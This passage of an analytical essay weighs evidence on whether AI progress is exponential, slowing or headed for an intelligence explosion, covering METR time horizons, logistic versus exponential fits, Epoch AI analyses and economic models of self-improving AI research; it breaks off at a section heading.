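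The counts, however, measure how many notable systems people build, not what those systems can do. A program that plays checkers and a model that does a day's work for a software engineer each add one to the total. If developers released fewer systems but each was far more capable, the curve would flatten while AI progress sped up.

The statistical case for the three waves is also weaker than it looks. They easily beat a simple exponential, but they have many more parameters. On a measure that penalizes extra parameters, they scored 168.6 against 168.9 for the log-periodic power law (lower is better). That formula comes from research on stock-market bubbles and describes growth that accelerates towards a critical date. So the data that supposedly count against a singularity fit a formula with a singularity almost equally well.

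The third wave's fitted inflection point falls within about a year of the last data point, as often happens with logistic fits. The agreement with the paper counts adds little support, because that series also stops in 2023, in the middle of the same boom. Jin and colleagues also fitted academic systems, industrial systems and collaborations separately. Those three fits give the third wave a combined ceiling of about 1,190 systems, nearly 30 percent below the ceiling from fitting the total, and all three have earlier inflection points. Unless many systems belong to none of these groups, the forecast depends heavily on whether the groups are combined before or after fitting.

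The waves that Jin and colleagues fitted could even support Kurzweil. Each wave has a much higher ceiling than the one before, by factors of 4 and then 26, and the gap between inflection points shrinks from 36 years to 31. Two intervals are too few to establish a trend, but nothing in the fit suggests that the third wave is the last. Jin and colleagues observe that each wave began before the previous one had finished, and they expect a fourth to emerge just as quietly.

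A forecaster using their method in 2000 would probably have missed the third wave, because it had contributed only about six systems by then, according to their curves. Even a perfect fit to the first two waves would have predicted a permanent ceiling of about 80 systems, but there were more than 700 by 2023.

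## Whether measured AI progress is bending

Jin and colleagues counted AI systems, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the models' ability by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its chart has become the best-known evidence that AI progress is exponential, so people who expect a plateau have also focused on it.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the working time a skilled human needs for a task that the model has an even chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the four-step method.

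1. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The average time of their successful attempts gives each task its length, t.
2. METR runs a model about six times on every task, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))) to those results. Here p is the model's chance of success, h is its time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.
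4. METR plots ln h against the models' release dates and fits a straight line, which means exponential growth in h.

If β is 1, the odds of success are h/t. A model with a two-hour horizon then completes half of all two-hour tasks, 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks. The formula in step 3 is a logistic curve, but it describes how success rises as tasks get shorter, not how it changes over time, so using it doesn't assume that the trend will level off.

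On this measure, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. Kwa and colleagues predicted that within five years AI would automate many software tasks that take people a month.

### Why percentage scores always flatten

Most AI benchmarks report the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, which follows an S-curve even if ability grows exponentially forever. On a benchmark made up entirely of one-hour tasks, again with β = 1, a model with a 15-minute horizon scores 20 percent. Two doublings of the horizon raise the score to 50 percent, and two more raise it to 80 percent, but the next two raise it only to 94 percent. In general, if ln h rises linearly with time, p is a logistic function of time with a ceiling of 100 percent.

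Splained's *Large language models are not improving exponentially* criticizes the management professor Ethan Mollick for drawing exponential curves through four percentage-score benchmarks. One of these curves, fitted to five scores on a test of professional work, would have passed 100 percent in April 2026. The criticism is right, but Splained then treats the scores' S-shape as evidence that AI is improving more slowly. That doesn't follow, because percentage scores would flatten as they neared 100 whether or not ability did.

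A time horizon has no upper limit, which makes it a better measure for this purpose, but equal steps in time horizon may not be equal gains in ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing scale of AI ability has equal steps, so claims of exponential growth or of a slowdown are hard to judge. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks in METR's data are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

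Time horizons grew faster once they passed half an hour, whereas a steady improvement in ability should have slowed their growth. METR's revised estimates of January 2026 put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). The horizon doubled every 5.7 months between the first two models and every 3.7 months between the last two.

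### A logistic curve that peaked in June 2025

In a February 2026 preprint, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argue that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

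The ceiling isn't stated, but it follows from the inflection point, where a logistic curve is at half its ceiling. METR's time-horizon estimates at the time were 94 minutes for a model released in April 2025 and 109 minutes for one released in July, so the curve was at about 100 minutes at its inflection point in June. The ceiling is therefore about 200 minutes.

The comparison of errors is much weaker evidence than it looks. Ge and colleagues measured the error on the raw scale, so it depends almost entirely on the long horizons of the 2025 models. If the horizons are in minutes, their curve typically misses by about 5 minutes and METR's by about 18, and 5 minutes is roughly GPT-4's whole horizon. They also fitted their curve to minimize this error, while METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair.

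The data also stopped just before METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, published in December 2025, about seven weeks before the preprint. The estimate was 289 minutes, well above the implied ceiling. Its 95 percent interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so it could not refute the curve, but including the estimate would almost certainly have raised the ceiling.

### Base ability times reasoning ability

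Ge and colleagues also offer a reason to expect a plateau. They divide a model's ability into two parts. One is the base model, which improves with more data and larger size. The other is reasoning, meaning the training that makes a model work through a problem step by step before it answers, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. The two parts multiply:

h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r).

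Here b is base ability and r is reasoning ability, which is zero for models without reasoning. Both follow logistic curves over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. In the fit, base ability has its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning ability on 6 June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

A theorem in the paper shows how a product of logistic curves can look exponential for a long time. Suppose k technologies multiply together, each following the same logistic curve, with inflection points at α, 2α, 3α and so on up to kα. Long before its inflection point, each factor grows like e^x, where x is time, so the product grows like e^(kx). After the last inflection point, the product is close to its ceiling. In between, it is roughly

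f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²).

The growth rate, meaning the slope of the logarithm, is k − x/α here. With three technologies, it starts near 3, drops to about 2 after the first inflection point and about 1 after the second, then approaches zero. So the theorem describes growth that slows in percentage terms throughout. In METR's data, growth has instead sped up, because doubling times have become shorter.

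The fitted model can produce such an acceleration because reasoning enters partway through, a case the theorem doesn't cover. Another new technology could speed up growth in the same way, but the model fixes the number of components at two in advance, and the plateau follows from that choice. New technologies can also sustain growth more easily when components are multiplied than when S-curves are added, as in the previous section, because a technology that multiplies ability tenfold has the same proportional effect however high ability already is.

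The errors don't provide much support for the two-part model either. The model has an error of 204 with logistic components and 2,875 with exponential components. If its reasoning term is made very small, the exponential version can match METR's exponential arbitrarily closely, and METR's has an error of only 340. The eightfold larger error must therefore come from how the model was fitted, not from the exponential shape.

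Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes progress will plateau without a further breakthrough, and they leave it to other experts to judge how likely one is. They consider continued exponential growth plausible, and say they aim to show how fragile forecasts of it are rather than make a rigorous forecast of their own. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, also calls for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts. Still, their curves yield predictions that have since been tested against later models.

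### What later models did

The first two rows of the table come from METR's January revision. The third comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), by a METR researcher, and the last from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on METR's latest update.

| Model | Date of estimate | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | January 2026 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
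| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a work week | Not given in the report |

Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, the same month as the preprint. By then METR had changed its tasks, which raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent. Raising the implied ceiling of 200 minutes by the same proportion gives a little over five hours, just below the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6. By November the best models had horizons of around 40 hours, so the simple logistic curve was far too low.

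METR's original exponential trend was also too low. Kwa and colleagues estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, at about 110 minutes. Doubling that every seven months gives 12 hours in November 2026, less than a third of a work week. Cotra made the same kind of error in January 2026, when her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Less than two months later, she considered that much too conservative.

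The exact figures are uncertain because METR's tasks were becoming too easy. Of the 228 tasks in the January suite, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. When a model completes nearly every task, the data can set a lower limit on its horizon but barely constrain the upper limit, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 reaches 66 hours. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the results had become more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one statistical mistake had lowered recent horizons by up to 20 percent.

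*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, gives results on a new suite with much longer tasks. Faisal's report puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, but most of the human completion times are now estimates. If the estimates are too high for the long tasks, growth would look too fast.

An independent check suggests that the estimated pace of growth is more reliable than the estimated horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that affects all tasks equally moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The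 check could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would affect the slope.

Progress could also slow without reaching a plateau. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, written in early 2026, attributes the recent speed to rapid growth in spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Reinforcement learning's share of all computing budgets can't keep rising so fast once it is sizable, so the post forecasts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. The slowdown had not appeared by November, since a doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year.

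### How long should an unexplained trend last?

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepts that all exponentials eventually flatten but argues that this is little help in predicting when. He puts the preprint first in a list of plateaus predicted too early, ahead of solar power forecasts and United Nations projections that falling birth rates would soon stabilize.

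Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what drives it. Without that understanding, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a process should be expected to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the present era of AI to 2019, so he expects it to last roughly seven more years, with a 22 percent chance that it ends in less than two.

The rule assumes that we are observing the trend at a random moment in its life. The chance that a trend of age a lasts at least another s years is then a/(a + s). With a = 7 and s = 2, that is 78 percent, so the chance that the trend ends within two years is 22 percent, as Alexander says. The median remaining life is seven years. Alexander calls this the average, but the formula gives an infinite average.

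Several trends from earlier sections can serve as a rough test.

- **Aircraft speed.** In 1953 the record had been rising for 47 years. The rule gives a 33 percent chance of an end within 23 years, and the last record came in 1976.
- **Transistors per chip.** In 2012, when Modis expected growth to slow sharply, the trend was 47 years old. The rule gives an 81 percent chance of eleven more years, and growth did continue at close to its old pace until at least 2023.
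- **World population.** In 1960 the hyperbola fitted nearly two thousand years of data. The rule gives it less than a 1 percent chance of failing within 15 years, but the growth rate fell below the formula in the mid-1970s.

The first two results are unremarkable, but the rule fails badly on the third. It gives the hyperbola an even chance of lasting until about the year 3900, long after the formula becomes infinite. Birth rates by country were a better guide, which supports Alexander's preference for understanding the process. Establishing how well the rule works in general would take a large list of trends, chosen without regard to how they ended, rather than three famous cases.

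The estimate for AI also depends on when the trend is taken to have started. Alexander mentions 2017 as another possible start, which would lower the chance of a change within two years to 18 percent. But he also says that the trend's age should be counted from the last time it changed shape. If that was the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024, the trend was 20 months old when he wrote, and the chance rises to about 55 percent. The change could be a further acceleration, so none of these figures is the probability of a plateau.

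The rule is most useful as a reply to people who expect a plateau soon but don't explain why. Ge and colleagues give a reason, the saturation of reasoning, but don't explain why no third technology would follow. Without that explanation, the trend's age is weak evidence that it will continue, but it is better evidence than the mere fact that exponentials end.

### Eight curves and no ceiling

A fairer comparison would test the curves on data they were not fitted to. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) did this for four measures: METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale; the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one score; an index of mathematics benchmarks; and WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to some date, checked its predictions for the next six months, then repeated this with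 one more data point each time.

The analysis compared eight curves: a straight line, separate lines for models with and without reasoning, a line with at most one break, and five curves that bend upwards, the steepest a hyperbola. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Separate lines did best overall, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as the others, but several of the upward curves did nearly as well. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

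This is good evidence against the claim that progress had already slowed by early 2026. It is weaker evidence against a coming plateau because, although the broken line could have detected a slowdown, none of the eight curves levels off at a ceiling. Adding a logistic curve to the same test would have been easy, and it would have shown whether the good fit that Ge and colleagues found also produces good forecasts. The three measures that sped up also concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best.

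Records since then show no bend. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives ECI scores of 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 166 for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's "The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026" gives 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 169 for GPT-6 Astra, so a model's score can differ by a few points between publications. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a five-point gain, the gap between Fable 5.2 and Astra, takes about four months.

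Another measure suggests that progress has recently sped up. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes OpenAI's data on how well its models predict a fixed sample of its own code before any further training. By METR's estimate, the models' prediction error has fallen four to ten times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break at that time. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use longer output, which can raise benchmark scores without improving prediction. These measures differ on whether progress has accelerated this year, but none shows it slowing.

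### Task lengths inside companies

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the benchmarks themselves are misleading. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he used data that OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI to compare the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time with estimates that convert ECI scores into METR horizons. According to Faisal, the task lengths were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. The converted estimates were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Forecasts from the original *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence, were more than 110 times as long for both companies.

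Other evidence also points to a large gap between performance on benchmarks and on ordinary work. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. Hong (2026) tested six models on work from Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard for an employee.

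Horizons that are 33 times shorter on real work than on METR's tasks are about five doublings behind, which is a year and a half if they double as quickly. A gap of this kind pushes back the date by which AI should be able to do a certain job, but it doesn't mean that progress is levelling off.

The 80 percent threshold can also exaggerate the gap. Suppose 15 percent of workplace tasks fail whatever their length, perhaps because the instructions are unclear or the model lacks access to a file. To succeed on 80 percent of all tasks, the model must complete 94 percent of the rest. With β = 1, that cuts the 80 percent horizon from a quarter of the 50 percent horizon to a sixteenth. If 20 percent of tasks were impossible, the model could not reach the 80 percent threshold at any task length.

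Naam's more relevant claim is that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either the METR extrapolation or *AI 2027* implies. If this continues, progress on real work may be following a slower exponential or approaching a plateau, but four months of data is too little to tell which. Staff may also give better models harder and vaguer tasks, which would hold the measured horizon down even as the models improve.

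METR's new suite includes a few tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. According to Faisal, however, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". That is progress, but two grades a year apart are too few data points to fit any curve.

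## Whether the objection reaches AI that improves itself

A slowing trend counts against Kurzweil's date for the singularity, but Good's argument for an intelligence explosion relies on machines designing better machines, not on a trend continuing. Slower progress in chips, patents or benchmark scores might delay the first machine that designs AI better than people do, without changing what happens once somebody builds it.

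### An argument from a mechanism

I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that an ultraintelligent machine could build a better one, which could do the same. He wrongly expected the first by 2000, but his argument doesn't depend on the date.

The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated the argument as three premises.

1. People will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
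2. Soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. Soon after that there will be superintelligence, as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

Each premise assumes that nothing, such as a war or a decision not to build the next machine, gets in the way. Chalmers thinks that if an explosion fails to happen, the most likely reason is that people or machines will not want one. He also thinks hardware trends are a poor guide to the date because software is the main obstacle. He could therefore accept much of the case against extrapolating growth curves and still keep his conclusion.

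The step to superintelligence depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer, intelligence doubles about every seven generations. The thesis does not have to hold forever, because a hundred such steps would multiply intelligence nearly 14,000-fold.

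Modis does not show that this mechanism saturates. He fits curves to what people have produced, and his most concrete constraint, slowing population growth, limits the supply of human minds. But a company can copy an AI that does research for as long as it has chips to run the copies. Sandberg concluded from his survey of growth models that copyable minds would make extremely rapid growth likely. Modis's general rule that all natural growth follows an S-curve covers AI too, but it implies only that an explosion would eventually end.

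Huebner's argument comes closer to applying to AI that improves itself, because if people have already found most of the major branches of technology, as he believes, fewer remain for machines to find. But he counted innovations per person and named AI as a possible exception to his forecast, so his figures cannot be used to test how much remains for machines to discover.

### Diminishing returns

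Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. In his example, a 10 percent gain in intelligence yields a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Compounded, these gains approach a ceiling only 21 percent above the starting point. Self-improvement itself would then saturate, which would defeat the argument even if every historical trend were still exponential.

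Chalmers replies that small differences in ability can have large effects. He gives the example of Alan Turing, who designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. The example shows that returns to intelligence can be large, but Turing worked when the field was new, so it is weak evidence that returns stay large. Chalmers also argues, more convincingly, that a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would still produce some of the effects of an explosion.

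The philosopher Thorstad rejects the proportionality thesis. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper cites evidence that exponential improvements in hardware have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. Transistors per chip rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

How much this matters depends on the scale. Chess strength is usually measured in Elo points, and each 400-point gain multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear gain in points is an exponential gain in odds. Chalmers had noted that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it fails on some rescaled version of that measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. The proportionality thesis is hard to test until someone chooses a unit that matters for designing AI.

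In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017), the computer scientist Toby Walsh also expects diminishing returns, and adds that being good at a task differs from being good at improving one's ability at it. The distinction is sound, and it rules out an explosion that starts from a chess program. But Chalmers's argument requires only one ability that can be used to improve itself, and he suggests programming. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems have autonomously beaten human experts on an AI safety research problem, but that GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

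In *The Slowdown Hypothesis*, a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti instead predict a slowdown. They accept that machines could in principle match human intelligence, but argue from the recent history of AI and neuroscience that progress towards this is slowing. They wrote in 2012, and measured progress in AI has since sped up, at least in programming and mathematics. An intelligence explosion also doesn't need human-like AI, only AI that is good at AI research.

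### The feedback as an equation

Yudkowsky treats Good's argument as a question about the returns from reinvesting intelligence in making more intelligence. Economists' models of innovation offer a way to quantify those returns.

Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much research a fixed stock of chips can do with it, and let E be research effort. Software then grows at the rate

(dS/dt)/S = g E^u S^(−b).

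The constant g sets the overall pace. The exponent u measures how much extra effort helps. At u = 1, twice as many researchers make twice the progress, and at lower values they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures how fast research gets harder as software improves.

If AI does all the research, better software means a proportionally larger research workforce. With suitable units, E equals S, and the growth rate becomes

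(dS/dt)/S = g S^(u − b).

The equation implies that each doubling of S takes 2^(b − u) times as long as the one before. Growth therefore speeds up if u is larger than b, meaning r = u/b is above 1, and fades if r is below 1.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, define r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. The two definitions agree exactly when u = 1, because the growth equation then makes S proportional, apart from the starting level, to cumulative research raised to the power 1/b.

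The table works through one accelerating case and one fading case. In both, u is 1 and the first doubling takes six months.

| Doubling | Months if b = 0.5 (r = 2) | Months if b = 1.5 (r = 0.67) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 4.2 | 8.5 |
| Third | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| Fourth | 2.1 | 17.0 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 24.0 |
| Sixth | 1.1 | 33.9 |
| All six (64-fold growth) | 17.9 | 101.4 |

Research gets harder in both cases, but in the accelerating case each doubling of software doubles the workforce while the work needed for the next doubling rises by only 41 percent. Each doubling therefore takes less time than the last, and all the remaining doublings would fit into 20.5 months. This growth is hyperbolic, so some limit has to interrupt it.

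In the fading case, software eventually grows with the square of time. Its percentage growth rate falls towards zero, but its level has no ceiling. An r below 1 therefore rules out an explosion but does not produce the plateau of a logistic curve.

The value of r determines whether growth speeds up, but how fast it speeds up depends on u − b. If u is 0.2 and b is 0.1, r is still 2, but each doubling takes 93 percent as long as the one before it, instead of 71 percent.

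### Estimating r

While people do the research, r can be estimated by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort. This works if both grow steadily, because E^u S^(−b) then has to stay constant.

The best-known evidence that research gets harder is in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom and colleagues, 2020). Chan and colleagues summarize it as showing that steady progress in fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development has required much more research over time. Doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s.

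That looks like strong support for saturation, but the same figures imply a high r. Research effort doubled a little over four times while chip density doubled about 21 times, which makes r about 5. Eth and Davidson cite similar estimates for hardware, between 5 and 7. Ideas can get much harder to find without stopping a feedback loop, as long as the output of research grows faster than the effort. (The effort in these figures includes spending on equipment. AI would replace only the researchers, so the relevant r is lower.)

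In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet makes a broader argument based on science, which already improves itself because discoveries provide better tools for making discoveries. Yet he considers its progress roughly linear, although the number of scientists has grown exponentially. If that were true of AI software, r would be close to zero. But his judgement about science depends on how one rates discoveries, which is the same problem of scale as with intelligence. Progress in AI software can be measured less subjectively, by the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance.

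Eth and Davidson rely mostly on estimates by Epoch AI that use this kind of measure.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (90 percent range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The last figure is their own rough calculation. The median algorithm improved by 28 percent a year, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 percent. They then allow for advances that these measures miss, such as better training after the main run, each of which might double r. Their best guess for r is therefore 1 to 4. If computing power stops growing, they lower it to between 0.5 and 2, and they put the chance of an explosion driven by software alone at 30 to 60 percent. The adjustments are judgements,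 and they are large enough to determine whether the estimate falls above or below 1.

Later that year, Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used the number of published papers to measure research effort. Their central estimates of r for three fields of AI were between 1.2 and 1.9. Language models were the only field whose whole 90 percent range, 1.07 to 3.21, was above 1. Their figures imply an r of about 0.95 when effort is measured by OpenAI's staff and computing budget instead.

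Papers are a poor measure of effort because ideas move between fields. Language models, for example, use a design feature inspired by work on computer vision. OpenAI's inputs, by contrast, leave out the academic research the company draws on.

Chan, Eth, Davidson and colleagues project progress from these central estimates, which average 1.40 for u and 1.01 for b. At those values, each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last. If software now doubles every 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

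The projection's value of u is suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6, although models of innovation usually assume that researchers partly get in each other's way. If u is 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months, which is slower than the original projection but would still worry anyone who feared it.

The more serious weakness is that r is estimated from past data. Ho and Whitfill point out that economists developed the model for inputs and outputs that grow by a few percent a year, whereas an explosion would multiply them many times over within a few years. Any estimate of whether Good's mechanism would accelerate therefore still has to extend a curve. Even if r is above 1 today, it might not stay there as software improves, and Chan and colleagues accept that it must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches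 physical limits.

### Computing power for experiments

The saturation objection is stronger when applied to inputs to AI research other than researchers. AI companies need computing power to test ideas by training models, and all the estimates come from years in which computing power grew fast. Some of the progress attributed to researchers in those estimates may have come from bigger experiments.

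The supply of researchers is unlikely to be the limit. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10¹³ tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and that a researcher's working day corresponds to roughly 500,000 tokens. That gives 20 million AI researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million once they allow for error. This assumes that an expert-level model would need no more computing power to run than today's models. However, the company could not give each of these researchers a large cluster of chips for experiments.

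Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing accounts for about two-thirds of AI companies' research spending, so in a standard economic formula, extra labor alone has only a third of the effect of extra labor and computing together. Dividing their estimates of r by three gives values between 0.4 and 0.63, which would turn the explosion into a slowdown. Even the top of the range for language models would be barely above 1.

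That formula still lets researchers substitute for computing power to some extent. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If the elasticity is above 1, enough extra labor can make up for missing computing power. If it is below 1, the available computing power eventually limits research effort. E then stops rising while S^(−b) keeps falling, so growth fades however high r is.

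Two versions of the calculation gave opposite results. Measuring computing power in total operations gave an elasticity of 2.58, well above the threshold. Measuring it by the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models gave −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

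Neither result deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they assumed, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training. This assumption also holds the number of full-size experiments constant, though the second version is supposed to track that number.

A limit on computing power can also be a long way off. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a post by Davidson, considers a formula with an elasticity slightly below 1. With equal weights on computing power K and labor L, the formula is

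effort = (½K^(−0.2) + ½L^(−0.2))^(−5).

When K and L are both 1, effort is 1. If L then grows without limit while K stays at 1, the L term disappears and effort approaches (½)^(−5), or 32. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* puts the maximum speed-up at about 30-fold. Under this formula, the rate of progress must level off, but only after it has become about 30 times faster.

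Much depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. This helps their case, but predicting how a known design will perform at a larger size is easier than discovering which new designs will work at that size. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, but this doesn't help if useful experiments must keep pace with the largest models, because those models grow by the same proportion.

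### Training time

New models also take time to train, currently three months or more for the largest. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, ignored such delays in 1985 when he described an explosion in speed. If computers double in speed after every two years of research, and AI running on them does the research, the doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years.

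*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) shows that this result requires the time for one trip around the feedback loop, which Ord calls the generation time, to shrink towards zero. If the generation time has a minimum above zero, AI can go around the loop only a finite number of times by any given date, so it cannot reach infinity. The hyperbola in the simple model comes partly from assuming that every improvement takes effect at once.

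Growth can still be explosive. In the r = 2 case from the table, suppose improvements take effect only every six months, when a new model is ready. If the first step still doubles the software level S, and the percentage gain per step grows with the square root of S, then S rises from 1 to 2, 4.8, 15, 76 and then 740 in two and a half years, compared with 32 under steady doubling. A minimum training time refutes the infinite version of the forecast, which Kurzweil never held, but most of the practical concern remains.

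Companies could also use efficiency gains to shorten training. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90 percent as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. Efficiency gains used to shorten runs can't also be used to improve models, so progress accelerates less. Davidson estimates that training time would multiply the time from fully automated research to strongly superhuman AI by one to three.

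### Tasks left to people

The model assumes that AI does all the research. If people still had to do 5 percent of the work at their present speed, progress could be at most 20 times as fast, even if AI did the other 95 percent instantly. Halving the human share would double that limit, so the outcome depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks.

World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes the same effect for the whole economy. As AI workers multiply, each adds less because the tasks only people can do limit total output. Automating those tasks fast enough can offset this and keep explosive growth possible. But if the feedback is only just strong enough to accelerate growth, the explosion may take decades to appear.

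Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the level needed to start an explosion, though newer systems are probably close. They have no data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate. One such task may be deciding what to work on when success has no clear measure. AI learns fastest where a computer can check its answers, so it might write and test code very quickly while people still choose research questions no faster than before.

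## How strongly AI now speeds its own development

Most estimates of r, the returns to research, come from years when people did nearly all the work. A more direct test is to check whether an AI company's own models are speeding it up. METR did this at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, between 12 August and 29 October 2026. A team equal to about two and a half full-time staff studied internal data on benchmarks, training and headcount, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

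### METR's findings at Anthropic

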